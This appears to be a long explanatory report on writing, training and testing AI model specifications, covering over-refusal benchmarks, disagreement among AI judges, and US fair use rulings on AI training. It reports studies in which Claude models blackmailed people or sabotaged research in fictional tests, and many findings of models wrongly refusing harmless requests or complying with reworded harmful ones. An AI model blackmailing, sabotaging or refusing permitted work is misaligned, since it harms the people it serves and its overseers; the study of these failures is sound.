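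They did this for ten small specifications and three models. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Each specification needed 277 to 720 pairs, at about four cents a pair, so the largest set cost less than $30.

The models didn't gain compliance by refusing more. On XSTest, over-refusal fell from about 51% to between 27% and 36% for Qwen and GPT-oss, depending on the specification, and stayed near 28% for Llama. The Qwen and GPT-oss figures are all multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the test used only 59 requests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

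Drawing small sets of rules from a specification can separate an exception from its ban. Suppose a specification states the ban on invented quotations as one rule and the permission for satire as another. Some sets will contain the ban without the permission, and refusing the dog speech will then count as compliant. Wang and colleagues also rank prohibitions above encouragements at the same stage of a conversation, so the ban could override the permission even when both rules are present. The drafter should keep an exception in the same rule as the ban it qualifies. The model that looks for violations should also try to provoke wrong refusals, since those break the specification too.

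*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the principles a model reports match how it responds. This could help users predict a model's answers, but the two would also match in a model that refuses all satire and says so. The developer would still have to compare the reported principles and the responses with the written exception.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

The best evidence that reasons help a model generalise comes from an unrelated problem. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values openly.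 When they trained on these answers with the instructions removed, the rate fell to about 3%.

A third, even less direct set of training data worked better. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas of their own and the assistant gave them careful advice. This set reduced bad behaviour as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Most of the benefit came from a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

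Users could read the reasons in this experiment, unlike the chains of thought in OpenAI's method. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the most effective extra instructions told the model to oppose deception and respect rules, and rewriting an answer can improve it in many other ways. Judging blackmail is also easier than judging whether readers will see through a deadpan joke. So reasons seem likely to help, but nobody has shown how much they help with an open-ended exception.

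Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated reasons from answers more cleanly, though with small models. They split each refusal in the training data into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation after it. They then trained models on either part or both and counted how many safe XSTest requests each model answered:

| Training data for harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
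|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |

A model trained on both the stock phrase and the explanation refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on explanations alone gave instructions. Specific explanations also worked better than general ones. Llama answered 80% of the safe requests when the explanation named the act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". Removing the stock phrase reduced safety slightly. On one set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral.

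Whether reasons help depends on the training method. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several methods of training on reasons, and only one consistently beat training on answers alone. It also found that the model must still learn the answers. For the speech in which the minister leaves the budget on a train, the training answer should therefore include both the rewritten speech and a specific reason, such as "readers could believe that a minister lost these papers".

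### Learning the word instead of the test

Training data can fit a wrong rule, as a biased set of decided examples can. Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 requests for invented quotations. The 100 permitted ones are obvious jokes, and each contains the word "satire" because the developer asked another model for "satire requests". The other 100 are believable fakes without the word. A model that permits a request only when it contains "satire" gets all 200 right. But it will refuse the dog speech when a user calls it funny without using the word "satire", and it will write a believable resignation speech for anyone who includes the word.

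Something similar happens with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless requests before it was trained to refuse the harmful originals, and all of them afterward. Mixing ordinary helpful answers into the training data lowered this only to 71%.

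The choice of harmless examples mattered much more than their number. With about 22,000 general harmless examples in the training data, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, the refusal rate fell to 1%. The model also became somewhat easier to misuse, as harmful requests on one test succeeded 8.0% of the time, up from 1.4%. These figures come from searching its responses for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a polite evasion.

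In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute wrong refusals to similarities in how a model internally represents harmful and harmless requests. Because of these similarities, training the model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones. They add an earlier training stage that pushes the representations apart, and report fewer wrong refusals with little loss of safety. However, one of their five tests of over-refusal reused the 250 harmless requests from that stage.

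A developer can do much of this with the data alone, by training on matched pairs like those among the decided examples. For the word "satire", that takes four versions of the same speech:

| What the finance minister announces | User says "satire" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| His dog has eaten the budget | Yes | Write it |
| His dog has eaten the budget | No | Write it |
| He has left the budget on a train | Yes | Change it so that a stranger would see the joke |
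| He has left the budget on a train | No | Change it so that a stranger would see the joke |

The word no longer predicts the right answer, so a model that relies on it gets half of these requests wrong. A few such requests may not be enough, though. If the developer adds 40 requests that break the pattern to the original 200, looking for the word still gives the right answer for 200 of 240, or 83%. Bringing that down to 50% would take 200 added requests.

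Several recent projects use pairs like these. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter for harmful requests, trains on pairs that share a topic and much of their alarming vocabulary but differ in intent. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the two requests in a pair name the same event, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy. Adding these pairs sharply reduced wrong refusals near the boundary, while the refusal rate stayed high for requests the model was meant to refuse. *SafetyPairs* (2025) found that matched images helped small classifiers most clearly when training examples were few.

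Matched pairs remove only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. If every permitted joke about a minister involves an animal, the model may learn to look for animals. Developers can find such patterns before training by fitting a simple classifier that uses only which words a request contains. If it predicts the right answers almost perfectly, the words it relies on show which pairs to write next.

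## Testing for consistency and over-refusal

After training a model on the exception for satire, education and news, a developer has to check whether the model's answers are consistent, whether different interpreters of the exception agree with each other, and whether the answers are right. A single "compliance" score combines these questions, even though they call for different remedies. A model that contradicts itself probably needs more training, but the exception needs better wording if careful readers disagree about how to apply it.

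### A measure for each question

To test a model's consistency, the developer submits two versions of each request and counts how often the answer changes. The second version can change any detail that is irrelevant under the exception, such as a finance minister's party or the user's spelling. If the answer changes for 18 of 200 requests, the flip rate is 9%.

Some flips happen by chance because a model can answer identical requests differently, so the developer should also repeat requests word for word. If 4% of answers change when the wording stays the same, the rewording probably explains only about five of the nine points. The developer can use the same count in the test with two sets of decided examples suggested by Rhodes's results.

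To measure interpretive disagreement, the developer asks several people or models for their answers and calculates the entropy. If p is the share of judges who answer yes, then:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With five judges, a 5–0 split gives 0 bits of entropy. A 4–1 split gives 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits, and a 3–2 split gives 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97. One dissenter therefore raises the entropy most of the way to its maximum of 1. An average of 0.72 could mean that every request had one dissenter, or that about three quarters of the requests split 3–2 and the rest were unanimous. Reporting the splits as well as the average helps distinguish these cases.

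Measuring whether the answers are right requires two error rates. The wrong-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the model refuses, and the wrong-permission rate is the share of forbidden requests that it fulfils. Both take the most work of these measures because people must first agree on the right answers.

Counting flips is an easy way to set a lower limit on the error rate. If a model answers both yes and no to the same request, one of the two answers must be wrong, so a flip rate of 9% means that at least 4.5% of the answers are wrong. Flips don't set an upper limit, because a model that never flips can still be wrong every time.

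### Five judges and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI judges disagree about whether a chatbot's answer complies with a rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and took 5,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges, each reading a rule, a user's message and the chatbot's answer. To save money, the researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and then the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

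For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The judges disagreed most about a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, and its average entropy of 0.81 implies that they split three to two in roughly half of all conversations. Part of the reason is probably that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so each judge had to decide whether an answer on another subject, such as a recipe, breaks the rule by not mentioning equality.

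He and colleagues then told all five judges to interpret the rules in the same way. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on the methods American judges use to read statutes. The "narrow" strategy applies the ordinary meaning of the words, for example, and the "broad" one serves the rule's purpose. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules:

| What the answer must do | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
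|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat any list as complete) |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (give every word a meaning) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (treat any list as complete) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, among others) |
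| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (reconcile the rule's parts) |

A shared strategy usually reduced disagreement, but even the best ones left plenty. The last column also overstates the benefit, because it shows the best strategy as chosen after the results were known. Some strategies caused new disagreements too. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 strategies had a net benefit once He and colleagues subtracted the disagreement it caused in conversations where the judges had previously agreed.

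Without instructions, all five judges leaned towards broad readings. This tendency could make a rule with an exception either stricter or looser, since reading "invented quotation" broadly forbids more and reading "satire" broadly permits more. The drafter should therefore state how to read the exception, including whether "satire, education and news" is a complete list.

Testing a single judge model with several strategies would have missed the most disputed rule. When one of the Qwen models applied the equality rule under different strategies, its answers hardly varied (the entropy never exceeded 0.03), but the five models disagreed about that rule more than any other. A developer who wants to find such rules needs models from different families or human judges.

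### Rewriting a rule until the interpreters agree

He and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement by rewriting the rules automatically. For this, they had one Qwen model play 12 interpreters, one for each strategy, and chose the five rules on which the interpreters disagreed most.

A smaller model received a rule and three conversations that the interpreters had disagreed about, and wrote ten revisions of the rule. The interpreters applied each revision to 100 disputed conversations. The revision with the lowest average entropy went into the next round, and the process stopped after ten rounds or when the improvement fell below 0.01. A second method trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based 80% on agreement among the interpreters and 20% on closeness to the original wording.

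These are the best revisions, with their average entropy on the 5,000 conversations, none of which had played any part in the rewriting:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
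| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions for small edits, but the first edit replaces a duty to speak against torture with a ban on supporting it. An answer that never mentions torture, such as a soup recipe, arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the revised one. The new wording may well be better. (He and colleagues' discussion mistakenly reverses the two wordings. Their appendix, which lists all 56 rules, gives "discourage and oppose" as the original.)

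Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these five revisions a majority saw no substantial change in meaning. But reading the two versions side by side may be too weak a check. If the same people had applied both versions to a request to summarise a slave owner's memoirs, they might have noticed that only the original seems to require criticism.

The reviewers did catch worse changes. A majority approved only one of the five revisions from the method that relied on prompting alone. That method turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Almost every ordinary answer breaks that rule, so it is easy to apply consistently.

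The exception for invented quotations could fail in the same way. Deleting it would nearly eliminate disagreement, because everyone would refuse every request for them. An automatic rewriter therefore needs a set of decided examples whose answers it may not change.

### Tests of published specifications

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*) used disagreement among models to find weak passages in the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They collected answers from 12 models, five from OpenAI, and had three evaluator models check samples of the OpenAI answers against the Model Spec.

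When the five OpenAI models gave similar answers, the evaluators faulted all five on 0.7% of requests. When the answers differed most, that share rose to 9.7%. If the evaluators reject a wide range of answers to the same request, the text may leave no acceptable answer. The request may also be difficult and every model got it wrong, so someone has to read these cases.

The evaluators often disagreed too. Depending on the pair, two evaluators reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1% of the answers and OpenAI's o3 only 35.5%, so a developer could cut the reported failure rate by about a quarter just by switching evaluators.

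One of their disputes concerned OpenAI's exception for transforming text that the user supplies. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Claude 4 Sonnet called this a violation because the exception covers the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Model Spec also lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. The text supports both readings, so more training wouldn't settle the dispute until OpenAI decided which passage prevails.

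A compliance check can also miss over-refusal. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some then gave useful safety advice and others offered nothing else, but all passed the compliance check. If an exception tells the model to offer the closest acceptable version of what the user asked for, the grader needs to check for that separately.

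*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets a more modest standard, that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own specification when another copy of that model is the judge. Anthropic's models passed 81.6% of these tests, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%, although Google's "specification" was a set of rules from a 2022 research project. The 20 requests for each rule were a deliberate mix that tended to draw both good and bad answers, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use.

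Some of the failures came from flaws in the specification. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required models to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant for giving instructions. The judges applied the wording correctly, but following it could have led to someone's death, so training on those marks would have made the models worse.

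OpenAI's own test suite is smaller and easier to interpret. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They used fewer than three conversations per clause, nearly all simple, and didn't weight the scores by importance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers, which may have helped it come first. Some of the shortfall is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

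The most useful feature for a drafter is the short note with each conversation that explains what counts as compliance. Guo and Wolfe added the notes to make grading more accurate, and point out that the notes could also help check whether a model interprets the text as intended without them. Suppose a grader approves an unmarked apology from the airport's chief executive when given only the written exception, but rejects it when also given the note. The drafter then knows that something in the note belongs in the exception.

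The median discards information that a developer should keep. Grades of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 pass, while 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 fail, although only one grade differs, by one point. A person should read answers this close to the passing line.

### A model's description of its own rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and then tested whether the models followed those policies. Mittal classed a described policy as absolute if it called for refusing every such request, conditional if it named circumstances in which the model would help, and adaptive if framing, such as a fictional setting, also made a difference. All four models described the same type of policy in only five of the 45 categories (11%). For 13 categories, o4-mini's description was too vague to classify.

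The match between description and behaviour ranged from 0.245 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.800 for o4-mini. But o4-mini seems to have scored well largely because it refused so much. It refused 94% of the plainly harmful requests, and every valid response it gave to a set of requests that Mittal describes as benign but toxic-sounding was a refusal. Refusing the benign requests barely lowered its score, because all 14,072 mismatches came from the harmful set. A test of an exception has to include requests that meet its conditions, or the most restrictive model will get the highest score.

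Mittal's data also include a severe test of rewording. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful requests in their original form and 23% of the reworded versions, which implies a flip rate of at least 44%. The refusal rate of o4-mini fell from 94% to 75%.

### Rules that depend on other rules

To apply an exception, a model has to work out both what the rule forbids and whether the exception lifts the ban. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot. The model under test read a conversation and a safety policy, and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. At the first level, the policy had about 16 independent rules. The second level added exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can tighten one, for about 29 rules in all. The third level expressed similar rules in invented terminology. The table shows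 how often a model's list was exactly right:

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These scores are much worse than GPT-5's error-free result in the judge experiment, but in that experiment the model had only one question to answer and saw arguments from both sides. In this test, a mistake about any one of 29 rules makes the whole list wrong. The answer key also comes from a majority vote of other models, and if 1% of its labels are wrong, about a quarter of the 29-rule lists contain an error.

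The longer list of rules may explain all of GPT-5.5's drop at the second level. If the model made mistakes independently and at the same rate per rule as before, the added rules alone would lower its score from 54% to about 33%. It scored 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.4%, below the 38% this calculation predicts.

The distribution of errors is better evidence that exceptions are difficult. Exceptions made up about a fifth of the rules at the second level, but they were the largest source of errors for most models. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked context that ruled it out. For example, a model makes this mistake if it approves a believable resignation speech because "satire" appears at the top.

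Breaking up the task helped a lot. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted, its score at the second level rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. The much smaller GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B improved from 2.0% to 42.3%. A grader for invented quotations should probably answer separate questions too, such as whether the text attributes invented words to a real person, which exception the request might fall under, and whether the facts meet that exception's conditions.

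### Over-refusal in 2026 models

XSTest, the set of 250 safe requests used for several results in the previous section, no longer separates leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's requests. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed, so one oversensitive judge can't explain the difference. Leading models therefore still over-refuse, though some of FalseReject's requests may be more debatable than XSTest's.

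Refusals are much rarer in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 WildChat prompts: 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those refusals were probably right, since the dataset may still contain harmful prompts.

An overall refusal rate can't show whether a model applies one exception correctly. If one request in a thousand is for satire about a real person, refusing all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to that rate.

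Tests on a single subject can reveal far larger problems. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (May 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The requests in each set describe the same task but have different targets, such as an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

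A low rate wasn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse and tried each five times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused just one of the 75 attempts. To take account of both kinds of error, Weidener and colleagues used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

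A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0, and a perfect model has a J of 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

This ranking assumes that refusing the risky requests in the main test was right, which is doubtful because they came with a legitimate research purpose. J is only as reliable as the decision about which requests belong in each group, and making that decision is the main difficulty with an open-ended exception.

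The source of a refusal also matters, because retraining a model won't help if a content filter outside the model is blocking permitted satire. On the 15 requests that models should refuse, all the refusals from Anthropic's models came from such a filter.

### A worked test with 100 matched pairs

Suppose a developer writes 100 matched pairs of requests for invented quotations, like the dog and train speeches. In each pair, the model should fulfill one request as asked but not the other. Sixty pairs ask for quotations from politicians and 40 ask for quotations from other people. The developer also rewords each of the 200 requests once, so each model gives 400 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the test records only whether the model wrote what the user asked for. A fuller test would also check whether the model offered a suitable changed version.

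Model A refuses everything. Model B writes whatever the user wants if the speaker is a politician and refuses otherwise. Model C tries to apply the exception and sometimes gets it wrong. The results are invented:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a flipped answer | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Wrong refusals | 200 of 200 (100%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
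| Wrong permissions | 0 of 200 (0%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Right answers | 50% | 50% | 91.5% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

Model B is perfectly consistent, but it gets one request wrong in every pair because its answers depend only on the speaker. A developer who measured only flips would rank Model C last.

The choice of which model to release depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the error rates. If a wrong permission is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, Model C loses 10 × 9 + 24 = 114 points, against 200 for Model A. If it is 20 times as bad, Model C loses 224 points, and refusing everything is the better policy.

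To measure interpretive disagreement, the developer asks five colleagues to independently apply the written exception to the 200 original requests. All five agree on 150, and they split 4–1 on 30 and 3–2 on 20. The average entropy per request is (30 × 0.72 + 20 × 0.97) ÷ 200, or about 0.21 bits. This figure measures disagreement about the text, so it doesn't depend on which model the developer tests.

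Comparing the colleagues' splits with Model C's 34 wrong answers shows what to fix:

| Colleagues' split | Model C's answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| 4–1 | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| 3–2 | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Nearly half of Model C's errors come from the 20 requests that divided the colleagues most. Excluding those requests lowers its error rate from 8.5% to 5%. Their correct answers are uncertain, and more training on them would only teach the model one side of a question the developer hasn't settled. The nine errors on unanimous requests are a better target for training, because the colleagues all agreed on how the exception applied and the model applied it differently.

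Even 100 pairs make a small test. If a model wrongly permits none of 100 different requests, its true rate of wrong permissions could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million such requests would result in 30,000 quotations that the model shouldn't have written. Rewording the same requests adds little evidence, because a model that misunderstands one version is likely to misunderstand the other.

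## Revising the exception and withdrawing old examples

An exception that passes its tests can still fail later, when users find new uses for the model or the developer changes its mind about an old decision. Fair use law has had trouble with both. The Supreme Court has revised its reading of section 107 several times without saying plainly which of its earlier statements no longer hold, and lower courts have kept quoting them.

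### A presumption the Supreme Court never withdrew

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. It added that commercial copying "would presumptively be unfair", and that courts could presume that it harms the market. Most newspapers, publishers and film-makers work for profit, so the presumption put them at a disadvantage when they claimed fair use.

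Ten years later, in *Campbell*, the Court criticised an appeal court for turning one sentence of *Sony* into a fixed rule, but implied that the sentence was still basically sound and that the appeal court had misread it. The Court also limited the presumption of market harm to "mere duplication for commercial purposes".

Many judges missed the correction. Beebe found 37 opinions between *Campbell* and the end of 2019 that cited the original presumption against commercial uses as if *Campbell* had never qualified it. Of these, 26 came after 2005, roughly one in ten of the fair use opinions from those years. Another 54 opinions since *Campbell* cited the presumption of market harm. Thirty of them left out its new limit, and all but three of these found no fair use.

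This doesn't prove that the old sentences changed any results. A judge who would reject the defence anyway has a reason to quote them, and the limit makes no difference if the defendant merely duplicated a work for sale. Still, Beebe blames the Supreme Court for the confusion because it "sought to reconstrue what it should have explicitly rescinded and replaced".

Judges also still quote the Court's statement in *Harper & Row* that factor four is "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", even though the Court later told them in *Campbell* to weigh all the factors together. Beebe, however, found no relation between quoting the line and the outcome of a case. Sag notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that a judge repeated the line without qualification in a 2025 ruling on AI training.

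### Google v. Oracle and Warhol v. Goldsmith

The Court's two most recent fair use rulings are hard to apply together. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned about 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied from the Java software platform into Android, its phone system. The lines let programmers use commands they already knew, and they did the same job in Android as in Java. The Court still held that the copying was fair, because Google had used the lines to build a new platform for smartphones. It also told judges to consider the public benefits of copying.

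*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The Court held that factor one favoured Goldsmith, since the photograph and the portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the licence was commercial. A new style or meaning was not enough to outweigh these two facts. The Court ruled only on this licence and did not decide whether Warhol could lawfully have made the portrait.

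So the Court found a new purpose in the exact copying in *Google* but not in the visibly different picture in *Warhol*. The rulings can be reconciled, because code is more functional than a photograph and the foundation was selling to the same kind of customer as Goldsmith. But the result depends a lot on how broadly the judge describes a purpose, as Netanel showed with the yearbook portrait. A lawyer for an AI company will describe training as the creation of a new product, as in *Google*, while a lawyer for authors will ask what the product competes with, as in *Warhol*.

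The Court also didn't list the older rulings that *Warhol* had overtaken, so litigants now disagree about which ones still apply. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners and so has an interest in the answer, contends in a brief against OpenAI that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions on which the defendants rely. The AI companies have an interest in arguing the opposite.

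We can't tell from the existing counts how much *Warhol* changed. Beebe's collection ends in 2019, and Travis's later period, 2017 to 2024, combines six years before the ruling with about a year and a half after it.

### The rulings on training AI models

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had taken many of their questions from Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions. Thomson Reuters sued Ross, even though Ross's users never saw the headnotes.

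Judge Stephanos Bibas changed his mind about fair use in this case. In 2023 he left the question for trial, partly because the parties disputed whether the training was transformative, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says he also doubted whether Ross competed with Westlaw and whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for AI training. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial, finding that factors one and four outweighed factors two and three. The ruling covered 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes, the ABA Journal reports.

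The Third Circuit appeal court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presents the decision as a much broader rule, that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Crews warned that the Kinko's ruling could be read too broadly in a similar way.

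In April 2026 the same appeal court had found that a website was probably entitled to reproduce technical standards word for word, because building codes had made them part of the law. The law firm Sterne Kessler writes that this decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the website had taken its market. The uses in the two cases differed in both purpose and market harm, so comparing the rulings doesn't show which difference mattered more.

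Two judges in California ruled for AI companies in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training of its Llama models on thirteen authors' books was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it.

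Both judges allowed the training, but they disagreed about which harms count:

| | *Ross* (Bibas, 2025) | *Bartz* (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fees for licensing works as training data | Count | Don't count | Don't count |
| Competition from the AI product | Counts | Doesn't count if the output doesn't copy the books | Can count, and could decide many cases |
| Was the training fair use? | No | Yes | Yes, on this evidence |

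Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a model can produce far more books than a schoolchild could.

Suppose a novelist later proves that AI-written imitations have cut her sales by a third, although none of them copies her text. She would lose on Alsup's reasoning but might well win on Chhabria's. A list of precedents that recorded only "training on books: fair" would omit this difference. As Sunstein suggests, when a developer first collects examples, it is useful for people to agree on an answer even if they disagree on the reason. But the developer should record the disagreement, because the different reasons may lead to different answers for a new kind of request.

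An appeal may settle some of these questions. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit refused on 2 December to rehear *Ross* and that the company plans to go to the Supreme Court. In its petition for rehearing, the company had argued that the judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria in June for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). *Bartz* ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which Mills says the court approved in July, so an appeal court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning. A New York judge has yet to rule on OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial.

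### Changing a policy by editing its examples

Unlike a court, which can't edit its old opinions, a developer can edit its examples. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in CaseLaw, a moderation system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. To label a new post, CaseLaw finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions. Each one that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

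The researchers collected 50,000 posts about relations between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted them into four levels of risk, from safe to high. The researchers then changed the policy by adding four exemptions, including one for educational content about the law and one for factual discussion of a single individual. These exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. For CaseLaw, the researchers updated the labels in the library and left the models alone. The table gives the share of posts at each risk level that each method labelled correctly, averaged over the four levels:

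| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with an updated library | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also retrieves examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model given examples that nobody updated | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model given the written policy and no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |

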